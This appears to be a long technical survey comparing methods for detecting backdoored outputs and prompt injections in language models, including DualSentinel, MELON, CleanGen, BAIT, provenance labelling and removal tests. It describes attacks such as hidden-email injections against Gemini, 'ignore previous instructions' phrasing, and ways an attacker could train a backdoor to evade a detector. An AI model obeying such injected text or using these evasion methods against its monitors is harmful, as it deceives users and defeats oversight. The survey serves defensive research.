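If the model always rewrote the prompt, the check would correctly dismiss Example A but could miss B and D. If it always carried out the original request, the check would catch both attacks but raise false alarms on A and C. Task flipping works best when the model rewrites harmless requests but still obeys triggers and injected commands.

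That expectation is reasonable for a backdoor, because training rewards the target output whenever the trigger appears, regardless of the rest of the prompt. It is less certain for an injection, because an injected command is ordinary text, and a new instruction can lead the model to rewrite it instead of obeying it.

### Why a harmless output can survive

**The model answers the question again.** Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can work on a text without following a question or instruction inside it (*LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*). They labelled the task "Instruction:" and the text "Input:", and used tasks such as rewriting and translation. When the input was a passage followed by a question about it, GPT-4o completed the rewriting task in 0% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 2% and Qwen2.5-7B in 3%. In most failures with this kind of input, the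 model tried to answer the question. Pang and colleagues used the same three models to test DualSentinel.

A question like Example A should be easier to rewrite than the passages, which averaged more than 800 tokens. Hwang and colleagues found that longer inputs are harder to rewrite. In a translation test, GPT-4o succeeded on 31% of inputs that averaged 362 tokens and 2% of those that averaged about 3,000. On multiple-choice reasoning questions of about 85 tokens, the success rates for rewriting were 56% for GPT-4o, 70% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

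Answering the question causes a false alarm only if the answer is also near-certain. The word "creatively" might lead the model to give a playful answer with varied wording. But the model could easily answer "Canberra" again, and DualSentinel's rule for short outputs would then flag it twice.

A model can't reword a web address, an error code or a quotation without changing what it refers to. Suppose a user asks for an invitation that includes a long registration link. Even if the model follows the changed task and rewrites the request, it will probably copy the link, and the copying can produce a lull. Example C has the same problem when the model turns "print this sentence" into "display these words" and leaves the sentence in quotation marks. Copying also helps to catch Example B, but only because the detector treats all copied strings alike.

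**The user wants the model to follow outside instructions.** MELON wrongly flagged 9 of 97 benign tasks on GPT-4o, a false positive rate of 9.28%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an external source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks are real security risks because nobody has verified the instructions. But the user did request them, so an operator who blocks them has to decide that the service shouldn't allow such requests.

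MELON would handle a simple case of Example C better than DualSentinel because it removes the user's words, and the sentence with them. But it would also remove a backdoor trigger the user had typed. DualSentinel keeps both the sentence and the trigger, so it can detect the trigger but is more likely to flag the sentence.

**The model refuses both times.** If a safety-trained model gives a standard refusal to a request for help with a crime, it might refuse again in nearly the same words when asked to reimagine the request, because the harmful content is still there. Comparing the two texts wouldn't show whether the refusal was forced, because a genuine refusal can match as exactly as the backdoored one in Example D.

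### Making the model rewrite instead of answer

The position of the added instruction can matter a lot. When Hwang and colleagues moved the translation instruction to the end of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's success rate on inputs that asked for code fell from 82% to 8%, which supports putting the new instruction first. An explicit warning not to answer questions in the text helped only slightly, and the model still translated only 13% of the passages that ended in a question.

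Clear boundaries around the original request might help more. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, studied messages in which a user pastes text for editing and types a casual comment below it. Models often put the comment into the edited text. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 19% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 32%. With markers around the pasted text, the rates fell to 2%, 3% and 12%. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers reduced all three rates to zero. A blank line had no such benefit for any of the 20 models tested.

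An operator could put similar markers around the original request and tell the model to rewrite everything between them. But the comments in this study contained no questions or commands, so the results don't show that markers would stop a model from answering "What is the capital of Australia?"

If they did, they might also stop it from obeying an injected command between the markers. The second run would then look harmless, and DualSentinel would dismiss a correct alarm. A prompt that reduces false alarms therefore needs testing on successful attacks as well.

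### Why an attack can disappear

With the long refusal as the target, DualSentinel detected at least 99% of attacks in every backdoor test, but its detection rate in the injection tests ranged from 86% to 100%. On Llama-2-13B with XSum, it detected 88.6% of Ignore attacks and 87.5% of Complete attacks, while ConfGuard detected 98.2% and 99.9%.

The re-run with a changed task probably missed some attacks. But the evaluation doesn't separate the two stages for this model, and DualSentinel's stricter entropy limit could also explain part of the gap.

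The wording of an injection affects how likely it is to still work after the task changes. "Ignore previous instructions" also applies to the instruction that DualSentinel adds, so it may cancel the flip. A hidden line such as "add this link after the summary" does not cancel the flip, and if the model rewrites the request without writing a summary, nothing triggers adding the link.

Some backdoor triggers may be fragile too. All four types that Pang and colleagues tested are exact words, which stay intact when the system adds text in front of them. But Wang and colleagues used a biblical style and a particular sentence structure as triggers in their ConfGuard tests. Adding a sentence in plain modern English at the start of the prompt could weaken these triggers, and could disable one that works only in the opening words.

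An attacker who knows DualSentinel's added instruction could also add training examples that contain both the trigger and the instruction, followed by an ordinary rewritten request. The model would then learn to print the target in normal use and omit it during the check. Similarly, the attacker could inject a command that applies only when the prompt doesn't ask for a creative version. Pang and colleagues report no tests against such attackers.

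Choosing the instruction at random from a large set would make this harder. In MELON, Zhu and colleagues tried five replacement tasks, including a grammar check and a translation, and between 0.95% and 1.43% of attacks succeeded with each. That is encouraging, but MELON's default prompt tells the model to execute any instructions it finds. DualSentinel's instruction does the opposite, so its wording may matter more.

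Another option is to run several flips and average the results. For MELON, Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability of a false positive from $n$ re-runs:

$$P(\text{false positive}) \le e^{-2n(\theta-\mu_B)^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold for the average similarity score and $\mu_B$ is the expected score for a benign action. With $\theta = 0.5$, $\mu_B = 0.3$ and 100 re-runs, the bound is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. A hundred re-runs would be far too expensive for most services. The formula also assumes that errors in different runs are independent, so extra runs only help with outputs that return by chance. Errors wouldn't be independent in Example C, where the user's sentence is in every version of the prompt and could return each time.

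### An experiment that would test the assumption

Neither Alpaca nor XSum is a dedicated set of factual questions, so the evaluation tests the hardest benign cases only indirectly. Pang and colleagues came close to a direct test when they ran DualSentinel on the benign requests that ConfGuard often misjudged, but they reported only its running time, not how many of them it wrongly confirmed.

A better test would start with several kinds of request likely to produce near-certain answers, such as settled facts, famous quotations, exact repetition, fixed JSON records and requests that the model should refuse. The experimenter would keep only those that the first stage flags, since the others give no information about the flip. For each kind, the experimenter would measure $s_b$, and a reader would note whether the model had rewritten the request, carried it out or done both.

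The attacks should use the same target strings. For example, the experimenter could take one sentence of about 20 tokens and have a user request it directly, hide a command for it in a document, and train it into a model as a backdoor. Since the length and wording stay constant, the target itself can't cause a difference in survival. The test would be worth repeating with and without markers, with several added instructions, and with an attacker who knows them.

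The operator should score each result twice, once by entropy alone and once also requiring that the near-certain text match. If the low-entropy stretch returns about as often after a user's request as after an injected command, re-running with a changed task can't distinguish the two, and the operator would need a different check for that kind of traffic.

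## Comparing with other samples, prompts and models

If changing the task doesn't show whether an alarm is real, an operator can make four other comparisons: change the prompt slightly, score the output with a second model, sample the same prompt again, or put the start of the suspicious string after unrelated prompts. Each method wrongly flags a different kind of benign output as an attack, so two together may settle a case that neither could settle alone.

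### Disturbing the prompt

Gao, Xu and colleagues developed the first of these checks, *STRIP* (2019), for image classifiers. It lays other pictures over the incoming image and records the class the model predicts for each altered copy. A benign classifier's prediction should depend on the whole image and so change when another picture covers part of it, but a backdoor trigger can fix the prediction whatever else is in the image. If the predicted classes have low entropy, meaning that most copies get the same label, STRIP treats the input as an attack. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the method beyond images.

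Pang and colleagues adapted STRIP to language models as a baseline for DualSentinel. They added random noise to the prompt and flagged the request if the output stayed similar. But a language model can usually answer a slightly damaged question. If Example A becomes "What is the captial of Australia?", the answer is still "Canberra", and it is as stable as a forced string. Noise heavy enough to change the answer would have to destroy the question, and might also destroy a trigger or an injected instruction. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors, reports more generally that detectors built for images often fail on language.

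Paraphrasing is a stronger disturbance. Pang and colleagues translated each prompt into another language and back, then used BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, to compare the outputs from the original and paraphrased prompts. They treated high similarity as a sign of an attack.

ONION examines only the prompt. It removes one word at a time and uses GPT-2, a small language model, to measure how far the prompt's perplexity falls. A large fall means the word didn't fit, as with a rare letter string such as "cf". Asking about a settled fact doesn't cause a false alarm by itself, but a typing error or an unfamiliar product name could.

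The table shows results for the long refusal as the target, averaged over all the attacks on each model family.

| Models | Dataset | STRIP TPR | STRIP FPR | ONION TPR | ONION FPR | Paraphrase TPR | Paraphrase FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 60.1% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 83.1% | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Llama-2 | XSum | 53.1% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 11.4% | 52.7% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | 70.6% | 58.7% | 22.2% | 1.0% | 28.3% | 34.5% |
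| Qwen2.5 | XSum | 72.3% | 48.3% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 23.7% | 32.6% |

In four of the twelve pairs, the check flagged benign requests more often than attacks, so an alarm was evidence that the request was harmless. None of the checks had both a high detection rate and a low false positive rate.

The averages combine attacks that STRIP detected at different rates. On Qwen2.5 with Alpaca, it caught at least 96% of backdoor attacks and 84% of injections through the system prompt, but only 27–35% of injections inside the user's prompt. Random noise may seldom hit a short trigger, and it would miss the system prompt altogether if it were applied only to the user's text. An injection in the user's prompt is longer and more exposed to the noise.

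Paraphrasing also produced many false positives on summaries. For Llama-2-7B, the false positive rate was 20–22% on Alpaca and 57–62% on XSum. This is probably because a summary has to report the article's content however the request is worded, so the two outputs get a high BERTScore even if neither contains a long near-certain run.

ONION's false positive rate on Alpaca was 67–99% with Llama-2 models but only 1% with Qwen2.5. ONION uses GPT-2 to score the prompt, so the model under test shouldn't matter. Differences in how the prompts were formatted for each model may be the cause, in which case the Llama-2 figures are a poor guide to ordinary requests. In Wang and colleagues' ConfGuard tests, ONION had average false positive rates of 3–10% but caught only 4–20% of attacks. It did best on rare letter strings in UltraChat, where it caught 54%. Attacks that use a sentence structure, a biblical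 style or an instruction in plain English have no odd word for ONION to remove.

On benign Alpaca requests to Qwen2.5 models, ONION multiplied the average generation time by 1.2, STRIP by 3.2 and paraphrasing by 5.3. An operator could reduce the average time by running these methods only on flagged outputs, but those are the outputs most likely to stay the same when the prompt is changed.

### Scoring the output with a clean model

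A backdoored model assigns its target string a high probability because of its training, and a model without that training should assign the same string a much lower one. *CleanGen* (2024) uses this difference to protect users during generation. The target model, which may have a backdoor, generates a few tokens, and a reference model calculates its own probability for each one. If the target model's probability for a token is much higher than the reference model's, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model and continues from there.

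Wang and colleagues turned this into a detector by comparing the model's normal output with CleanGen's version and flagging the request if their meanings differed too much. Pang and colleagues treated significant differences between the two models' probabilities as a sign of an attack.

| Test | Model | Dataset | CleanGen TPR | CleanGen FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | SIQA | 94.5% | 16.3% |
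| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | UltraChat | 71.0% | 2.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 80.3% | 54.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2 | Alpaca | 96.8% | 100% |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2 | XSum | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| Pang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | XSum | 58.6% | 92.5% |

Pang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to a gap in ability between the target model and its reference. In Example A, a strong target model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.999, while a weak reference gives it 0.04 and gives "Sydney" a higher probability. The ratio of about 25 looks suspicious, but the strong model's high confidence is justified. The more capable the target model is relative to its reference, the more often correct answers will have high ratios.

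Size differences can't explain all of the false positives. The Llama-2 reference had 7 billion parameters, and the false positive rate was at least 99% even for the target of the same size. For Qwen2.5, the reference had 1.5 billion parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter target produced slightly fewer false positives than the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in fine-tuning data also matter. Fine-tuning makes a model more confident in facts and phrasings that the reference never learned, including a company's product names and standard sentences.

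How a detector combines its evidence could also matter. If one suspicious token is enough to flag an answer and 1% of benign tokens are suspicious, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of a false alarm, assuming independence. Comparing the meaning of whole outputs is less sensitive to individual tokens, which may be one reason for the low rate on UltraChat.

The best reference would be the same model with the same fine-tuning, without the tampered examples, but anyone who had that model could use it instead of the target model. Wang and colleagues add that the reference must be clean and share the target model's tokenizer. *CleanGen* reports that the method still works with a backdoored reference. But it could hardly work if both models had the same backdoor, because both would give the backdoor's target output a high probability.

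CleanGen is also poorly suited to prompt injection. The reference model reads the same prompt, so it may follow the same injected instruction and give the link in Example B just as high a probability. The results for Qwen2.5 fit this explanation. CleanGen caught every backdoor attack with the long target, but only 5% of Complete injections and 12% of Tree injections on Alpaca, and 3% of each on XSum. Pang and colleagues attribute the low detection rates on Qwen to the small reference model's limited ability, but the same model was good enough to expose all of those backdoors. Reading the same prompt helps in Example C, where both models copy the user's sentence and no gap appears.

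Estimates of the overhead differ widely. Pang and colleagues found that CleanGen added about 4% to the generation time in tests on Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues measured an increase from 5.42 to 13.12 seconds and about 7 GB of extra memory. Their version has to compare two complete outputs, which alone would roughly double the time.

### Sampling the same prompt again

A third check is to run the same prompt several times and compare the answers. The temperature must be above zero, since a model that always picks the most likely token will normally give the same answer each time.

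The comparison can cover wording or meaning. Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning. Software first sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If a share $P(C_i)$ of the answers falls into group $C_i$, the semantic entropy is

$$H(M) = -\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i)$$

Replacing the groups with exact strings gives the entropy of the wording, $H(W)$. Since each string belongs to one group, the two are related by

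$$H(W) = H(M) + H(W \mid M)$$

The last term measures how much the wording varies among answers that mean the same thing. It can distinguish a settled fact from a forced string even when the semantic entropy is the same for both. If ten answers to Example A consist of five that say "Canberra", three that say "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and two that say "It's Canberra", the semantic entropy is zero, but the entropy of the wording is 1.03 nats. If the backdoor in Example D prints the same refusal ten times, both entropies are zero.

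Exact repetition in Example C also gives zero for both, as do a one-word answer, a fixed JSON record and a stock refusal. Example B needs a different comparison because the summary before the link will vary. An operator would have to look for a long phrase that appears in every sample, but this search would also find any link the user had asked for.

Resampling provides less new information than it seems to. If a run contains 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, a second sample that reaches the start of the run will repeat all of it with a probability of

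$$0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$$

This is true whatever made the model certain. Resampling can show whether the model might have avoided the run by starting its answer differently. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" may be near-certain once the model has written "The", but another sample might begin with "Canberra". Resampling is most useful with services that don't report token probabilities, because it needs only text.

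Alignment training weakens the check because it can narrow a model's options most at the start of an answer, as the branching-factor study found. If a model uses its most common wording 70% of the time, the chance that ten samples all use it is about 3%. At 95%, the chance is 60%. An operator therefore has to measure how often the model in use repeats benign answers word for word.

There appears to be no published test of semantic entropy as a detector of forced strings. The closest is by Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, who look for models that push a fixed opinion on a topic. Their method, RAVEN, combines low semantic entropy with disagreement between models:

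$$S = 0.4 \times \text{Confidence} + 0.6 \times \text{Divergence}$$

Confidence is 100 when all of a model's answers mean the same thing, so that semantic entropy is zero. Divergence measures how many other models disagree with the answer and how strongly. By default, RAVEN reports a case only if $S$ is at least 85. A confidence of 100 adds only 40 points to $S$, so the case also needs a divergence of at least 75. "Canberra" would score only 40 because the other models would agree.

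To test RAVEN, Min and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100 negative answers about a public figure and 100 answers on other subjects. RAVEN flagged every test prompt about that person for Mistral and Llama-2, 83% of them for a DeepSeek model and 71% for Llama-3.1. The test involved an opinion expressed in varied wording, which token entropy would probably miss, so the results don't show how well RAVEN would detect a fixed string.

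RAVEN also flagged models that nobody had tampered with for the study. Across five models, it found anomalies in 9 of 12 sensitive topics, and the 12 highest-scoring cases all had a semantic entropy of zero. In one, GPT-4o consistently wrote that a cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, while the other models acknowledged trade-offs. Min and colleagues say such uniformity can come from biases in the training data or from a tendency to give an idealised answer, and they treat a flag as a reason for review. Comparing models also has the same problem as CleanGen, since a model that has learned a fact the others haven't will give answers that are both consistent and unusual.

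Min and colleagues took six samples per prompt, so checking one output this way requires generating several more answers. Comparing the meaning of every pair among six answers, in both directions, takes up to 30 judgements by another model. Comparing exact wording takes very little computation once the samples exist.

Repeated sampling is suitable for checking an output that already looks suspicious, but not for finding a hidden backdoor. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) repeated 20 ordinary prompts on each of six backdoored models. This exposed a backdoor in only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model, presumably because an ordinary prompt seldom contains the trigger. When they instead fed each output back as the next prompt, the text drifted towards the fine-tuning data, which exposed backdoors in five of the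 six models.

### Completing the string after unrelated prompts

Backdoor training also teaches a model how the target string continues. Each target token comes after the trigger and all the earlier target tokens, so the earlier tokens can become a cue even without the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues use this in *BAIT* to scan models for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the target.

BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each one, it builds a string step by step, mostly by choosing the next token with the highest average probability across the prompts. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the prompts and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ is the string, the average at step $t$ is

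$$Q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid x_i, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

In a benign model, the continuation should depend on the prompt. For example, after "Click", a question about national parks and a request for a recipe lead to different sentences. If the model has a backdoor that makes it print "Click <malicious link> for more information", both prompts may lead to that sentence. BAIT averages $Q(t)$ over each candidate string to get a Q-score, and reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

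Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on $Q(t)$. At typical poisoning rates, it is approximately

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole target when the trigger is present and $m$ is its length in tokens. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, the bound for the last token is 0.78, even though the prompt contains no trigger.

In tests on four recent kinds of backdoor, tampered models scored 0.91–0.94 and benign ones 0.23–0.57. Precision averaged 98% across the main set of open models. The exception was a group of ten Mistral models, where BAIT flagged one of the five benign models. Average scan times ranged from about 4 minutes for small Llama-2 models to 95 minutes for Gemma2-27B, partly because newer models have larger vocabularies.

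An operator with a flagged output already has the suspicious string and can skip the search. The operator only needs to put the string's first few tokens after each of 20 unrelated prompts and check whether the model's short completions supply the rest. The service must let the operator write the start of the model's answer, and calculating a Q-score also requires token probabilities.

The check can miss a real target when only one token is supplied. In one backdoored model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". Averaged over 20 prompts, the probability of "have" after "We" was only 0.17, lower than the 0.26 for "are". Once BAIT had tried "have", the next target token had a probability of 0.99. Supplying more tokens avoids such a miss, but also makes it easier for the model to recognise benign text.

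Famous text and backdoor targets both pass because their opening words have just one likely continuation. For a backdoor target, this follows from the lower bound's assumption that the target appears only in the tampered training examples. "To be, or not to be" has the same property because the model has seen the speech so often. Five or six tokens would reveal which text was meant, but a single token such as "To" wouldn't, which may be why benign models score low in BAIT's own tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on this similarity between backdoor targets and memorised text when they extract tampered examples.

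Predictable formats could cause the same problem. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT flags a model that keeps giving a high probability to the same continuation, whatever the prompt. A model without a backdoor could also meet that test after the first few tokens of a licence header or a standard block of code.

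Excluding well-known strings would reduce false alarms, but nobody can list every speech, licence and code template that a model has memorised. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends a similar exclusion for scanners that search for triggers. They should leave out words such as "magnificent", which naturally push a model towards judging a review positive.

Running the same test on models from other developers could help distinguish a backdoor from memorized text. Several models should be able to complete a famous speech, but only the tampered model should complete a backdoor's target text. A company's standard disclaimer, learned in fine-tuning, would still look like a backdoor because other developers' models wouldn't complete it. Reese and colleagues warn that models can also develop "natural trojans", exploitable shortcuts learned from the training data without any attacker, so an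 unusual association is not proof of tampering.

Refusals are difficult too. One backdoor in Shen and colleagues' tests made a translation model print "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", which is closer to a stock refusal than to the attacker's wording. The Q-score distinguished the tampered model (0.944) from the benign one (0.567), but the recovered text alone would not have.

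An attacker can weaken the signal by scattering pieces of the target through normal training answers. In Shen and colleagues' test, the Q-score fell below 0.9 only after they altered 40% of the training examples, which cut the model's performance on clean prompts by a third. Prompt injections avoid the check without any change to the training data, because the model never learned the string. In Example B, the model copied the link from the email, so it has nothing to copy when given an unrelated prompt.

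### The checks on the four examples

The entries below are inferences from how each check works and from the results above.

| Check | A: capital of Australia | B: injected link | C: exact sentence for the user | D: backdoored refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or paraphrase | Likely false alarm | Caught if the instruction survives and the output stays similar | Likely false alarm if the sentence survives | Caught if the trigger survives |
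| Word removal (ONION) | No alarm | Usually missed | No alarm unless the prompt contains odd words | Caught if the trigger is an odd word |
| Clean reference model (CleanGen) | False alarm if the reference is less certain | Missed if the reference obeys too | No alarm if the reference copies too | Caught |
| Repeated samples, comparing wording | False alarm if the wording never varies | Caught if the check looks for repeated phrases | False alarm | Caught, but a genuine refusal may look the same |
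| Completion after unrelated prompts | No alarm for "Canberra"; possible false alarm for a full sentence | Missed | No alarm unless the sentence is well known | Caught, but a stock refusal may also pass |

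## Finding out who supplied the wording

Examples B and C can have the same token probabilities, so the operator has to find out who dictated the string. In B it was whoever wrote the email, and in C it was the user, who was entitled to do so. The operator can often tell this from the input, because the application that builds the prompt takes each piece of text from a known source.

A demonstration against Google's Gemini closely resembled Example B. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes how a researcher hid an instruction in an email in white text of size zero. Gmail displayed a blank space, but Gemini read the underlying code. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a warning in the attacker's exact words, claiming that the user's password was no longer safe and giving a phone number to call. Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions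 and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Google also said that nobody had yet used the trick in a real attack, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*.

Figueroa reports no token probabilities, but Gemini probably assigned probabilities near 1 to the warning's tokens as it copied them. The evidence of an attack was in the email, where the sender had written both the warning and the command to add it.

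### Labelling the input

The application should record the source of each piece of text before joining the pieces into one prompt. Four labels cover most systems: system prompt, user message, retrieved text and tool result. The application also needs to store where each piece starts and ends, since the model receives a single stream.

These labels have to come from the application, because an attacker can write anything inside the text. The hidden instruction in the Gemini demonstration sat between tags named "Admin", which made it look as if someone in charge had written it. Labels also record who delivered the text, which isn't always who wrote it. A user may paste a stranger's email into a message, and an attacker who intercepts the connection can replace the user's message. Comparing the system prompt with a stored copy would at least reveal whether someone had changed the prompt.

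Text that the model writes needs a label too, based on what the model used to write it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, rank sources from most to least trusted: the system's own constants, the user, tool outputs and external content. When a new value combines two others, it keeps both sets of sources and the lower of the two trust levels:

$$O = O_1 \cup O_2 \qquad\qquad \tau = \min(\tau_1, \tau_2)$$

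A summary that draws on the user's request and an outside email therefore has two sources and the trust level of the email.

The PACT system sets a separate trust requirement for each part of an action. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient. With correct source labels, PACT blocked every attack without blocking any legitimate actions in its developers' diagnostic tests. When software had to work out the labels automatically on 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly only 77.4% of the time, which is a good reason to record sources while building the prompt.

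Even perfect labels don't settle Example B, because a summary is supposed to contain material from the email, and PACT doesn't cover harmful text inside content that is allowed to come from outside. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) requires that the user's intent authorises a sensitive value and that the value comes from an allowed source, but it doesn't cover this kind of attack either. The operator also has to find the instruction that called for the link.

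Showing the labels to the model isn't enough either. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested open models on 450 tasks with rules about which sources could support each decision. The models responded to a source's authority, but text without authority still influenced their actions.

### Searching for the string and the instruction

Once the input has labels, the operator can start with an ordinary text search.

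1. Search every labelled part for the near-certain string. Ignore differences in capitals and spacing, decode web formatting, and include text that a human reader wouldn't see.
2. Note every part that contains the string, since there may be more than one.
3. Search the same parts for an instruction that calls for the string, such as "include this at the end" or "reply only with".
4. Decide whether the author of that instruction had the right to fix the wording.

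The third step is necessary because the string and the instruction can have different sources. Suppose the user asks for a summary of an invitation and adds, "Include the registration link." The link comes from the email, as in Example B, but the user asked for it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. The agent has to use a tool to look up Alice's account number, but supplying the number doesn't give the tool the right to choose the recipient.

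An exact search fails if the instruction tells the model to translate a phrase or join several fragments. *AttnTrace*, by Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), instead uses attention weights to find the passages behind an output. It averages only the highest weights in each passage, because most tokens in an influential passage carry little information. It also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages, so that passages supporting the same output don't divide the attention between them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, it found injected instructions with a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the earlier method TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds per case instead of more than 100. If the model is closed, the operator can run the analysis on an open one.

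*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of tracing with a judgement about the instruction. Its detector selects the passages that received the most attention and gives them to a second model, along with the user's task, the output and written rules about what counts as an injection. Unlike most of the methods below, it covers text answers as well as actions. In a test on summaries of government reports, two kinds of injection succeeded 86% and 89% of the time without a defence, and 6% and 0% with AgentWatcher. When there was no attack, AgentWatcher didn't change the quality of the summaries.

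Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest one rule that exempts instructions from a source named in the user's task, such as Alice's email when the user asks the agent to read it. That rule would let Example B through, because its hidden instruction is in the email the user wanted summarised. A safer rule would exempt only instructions that the user asked the model to carry out.

Asking the model where it got the wording may not work, because an attacker can inject a further instruction to cite the wrong passage, as Wang, Geng and colleagues point out. Even without an attack, the model doesn't seem to check the document before reporting its source. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether an answer had come from a document or from their own knowledge. Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its report. Replacing the stored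 internal state from the question and answer changed the report every time, even though the words stayed the same. The report therefore depends on traces of earlier processing, and the study doesn't establish how reliable they are.

### Removing one part at a time

A search finds possible sources, and a removal test shows which of them affected the output. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure the support that part $X$ of the input gives to an output $Y$ as

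$$\Delta_X = \ln P(Y \mid C) - \ln P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

where $C$ is the full input and $C \setminus X$ is the input without that part. They divide the result by the number of tokens in $Y$, so that long outputs don't automatically get larger scores. Kim and colleagues apply this to an agent's actions, but the same calculation works for a link in a text answer.

The table shows it applied to a 15-token link that follows a summary. The probabilities are invented, and each is for the whole link. The operator keeps the summary in place and removes either the user's request or the email.

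| Who asked for the link | Full input | Request removed | Email removed | User's support per token | Email's support per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in the email (Example B) | 0.90 | 0.80 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.008 | 3.06 |
| The user, who typed the link (like Example C) | 0.90 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.85 | 3.06 | 0.004 |
| The user, who asked for the link in the email | 0.90 | 0.01 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.30 | 3.06 |

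In the first row, removing the request gives $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.80 \approx 0.118$, or 0.008 per token, so the link hardly depends on what the user wanted. Removing the email makes the link almost impossible, because the model no longer has anything to copy. The pattern is reversed in the second row. The model was equally certain in both cases with the full input, so only the removals reveal the difference.

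The third row is harder because the link is legitimate, even though the email supports it about ten times as strongly as the user's request does. One test is to delete only the sentence in the email that asks for the link. In Example B, this should make the link much less likely. The email in the third row has no such sentence.

A removal test can also miss a source. If an attacker has put the same instruction in two documents, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither appears to be the source. The operator should remove all copies together. The attack can also persist in the model's own earlier text, for example if the model wrote "I need to add this link" in its reasoning. Kim and colleagues therefore use a placeholder to replace reasoning that comes after the suspicious text. Without this step, the average attack success rate in their tests rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

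Calculating $\Delta_X$ requires a service that can score a string the operator supplies. Kim and colleagues used a smaller open model as a stand-in and found that models with more than 12 billion parameters worked nearly as well as the full-sized one. An operator without access to any probabilities can still remove part of the prompt, run it again and see whether the string reappears.

### MELON and the missing user request

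MELON, by Zhu and colleagues, automates the "request removed" column by re-running an agent without the user's task. Its premise is that a successful injection takes over the agent's next action, so the action no longer depends on the user's request. A legitimate action should change or disappear when the request is removed.

Zhu and colleagues found that when they deleted the request, the model sometimes treated the retrieved data as examples and invented similar tool calls. MELON therefore replaces the request with a neutral one that tells the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. It also merges all the tool results into one block and adds two sample conversations to show the model what to do.

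The two runs may also reach the attacker's task at different times. An agent that sees the user's request may finish the user's task first, while in the masked run it can start on the attacker's task immediately. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the masked run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. It converts the calls into short descriptions and reports an attack if the similarity between a description from each run exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients.

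The researchers tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office agents. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 pairs of a user task and an attack. The table shows averages over four ways of phrasing the injection, except in the columns for tasks without an attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, MELON | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, MELON |
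|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% | 69.1% | 58.8% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% | 46.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% | 54.7% | 46.3% |

One attack, which presented the injection as an important message and mentioned the user and the model by name, was much stronger than the average. It succeeded against GPT-4o 51.0% of the time without a defence, but less than 1% with MELON. However, GPT-4o completed 12 fewer of the 97 legitimate tasks with MELON, and the nine false alarms on delegated instructions can explain at most nine of those. Also repeating the user's request in the prompt recovered most of this loss, raising completion to 76.3% with an attack success rate of 0.3%.

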